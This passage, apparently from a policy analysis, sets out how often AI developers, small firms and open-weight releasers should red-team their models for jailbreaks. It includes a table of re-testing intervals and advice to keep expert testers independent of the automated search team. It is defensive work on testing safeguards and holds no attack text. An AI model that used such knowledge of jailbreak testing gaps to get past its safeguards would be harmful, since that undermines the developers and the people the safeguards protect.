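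The EU Code allows small and medium-sized companies to put less detail in their reports and to ask regulators for help with monitoring. This reduces paperwork but doesn't make a dangerous model safer. Under the cost rule, a small developer can reasonably test less often if its model has few users or weak abilities, since H is then lower. A lack of money alone doesn't justify a longer interval. Small developers with highly capable models need shared testing tools, or a public body that tests for them.

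Re-testing is easier for the many small companies that build products on another company's hosted model, because the model's developer can search for universal jailbreaks on everyone's behalf. The small companies mainly have to test what they have added, such as instructions, documents and tools, and repeat those tests when any of these changes or when they move to a new model version.

The intervals below are judgments based on the estimated rates, and a developer with better data on its own system should adjust them.

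| Jailbreak and release | Main policy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any forbidden output, hosted model | Automatic replay after every change, with a monthly sample of new attacks | Successes are certain, so the aim is to notice when things get worse |
| Narrow harmful jailbreak, hosted model | Triggers and a standing bounty, with a full test every one to three months | The harm usually builds up gradually, so the cost rule applies |
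| Universal jailbreak in a heavily defended domain, hosted model | Continuous automated search and a standing bounty, with outside experts after major triggers and at least every three months | One success can do permanent harm, and the probability rule gives intervals too short for people |
| Product built on another company's model | Tests after changes to instructions, tools or model version | The model's developer is better placed to search for universal jailbreaks |
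| Open-weight model | The heaviest testing before release, then tests to inform hosts and the next version | Nobody can patch the copies that people have downloaded |

For a heavily defended hosted model, the quarterly expert test is meant to catch any attacks the automated search misses. The testers should work independently of the team that runs the search and should not see that team's list of known attacks until they have finished. Otherwise, they may only find attacks the developer already knows about.

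Neither rule applies to open-weight models, because both assume that a developer who finds a jailbreak can stop it. Testing these models after release can still warn companies that host them and show what to improve in the next version, but most of the testing budget is better spent before release.
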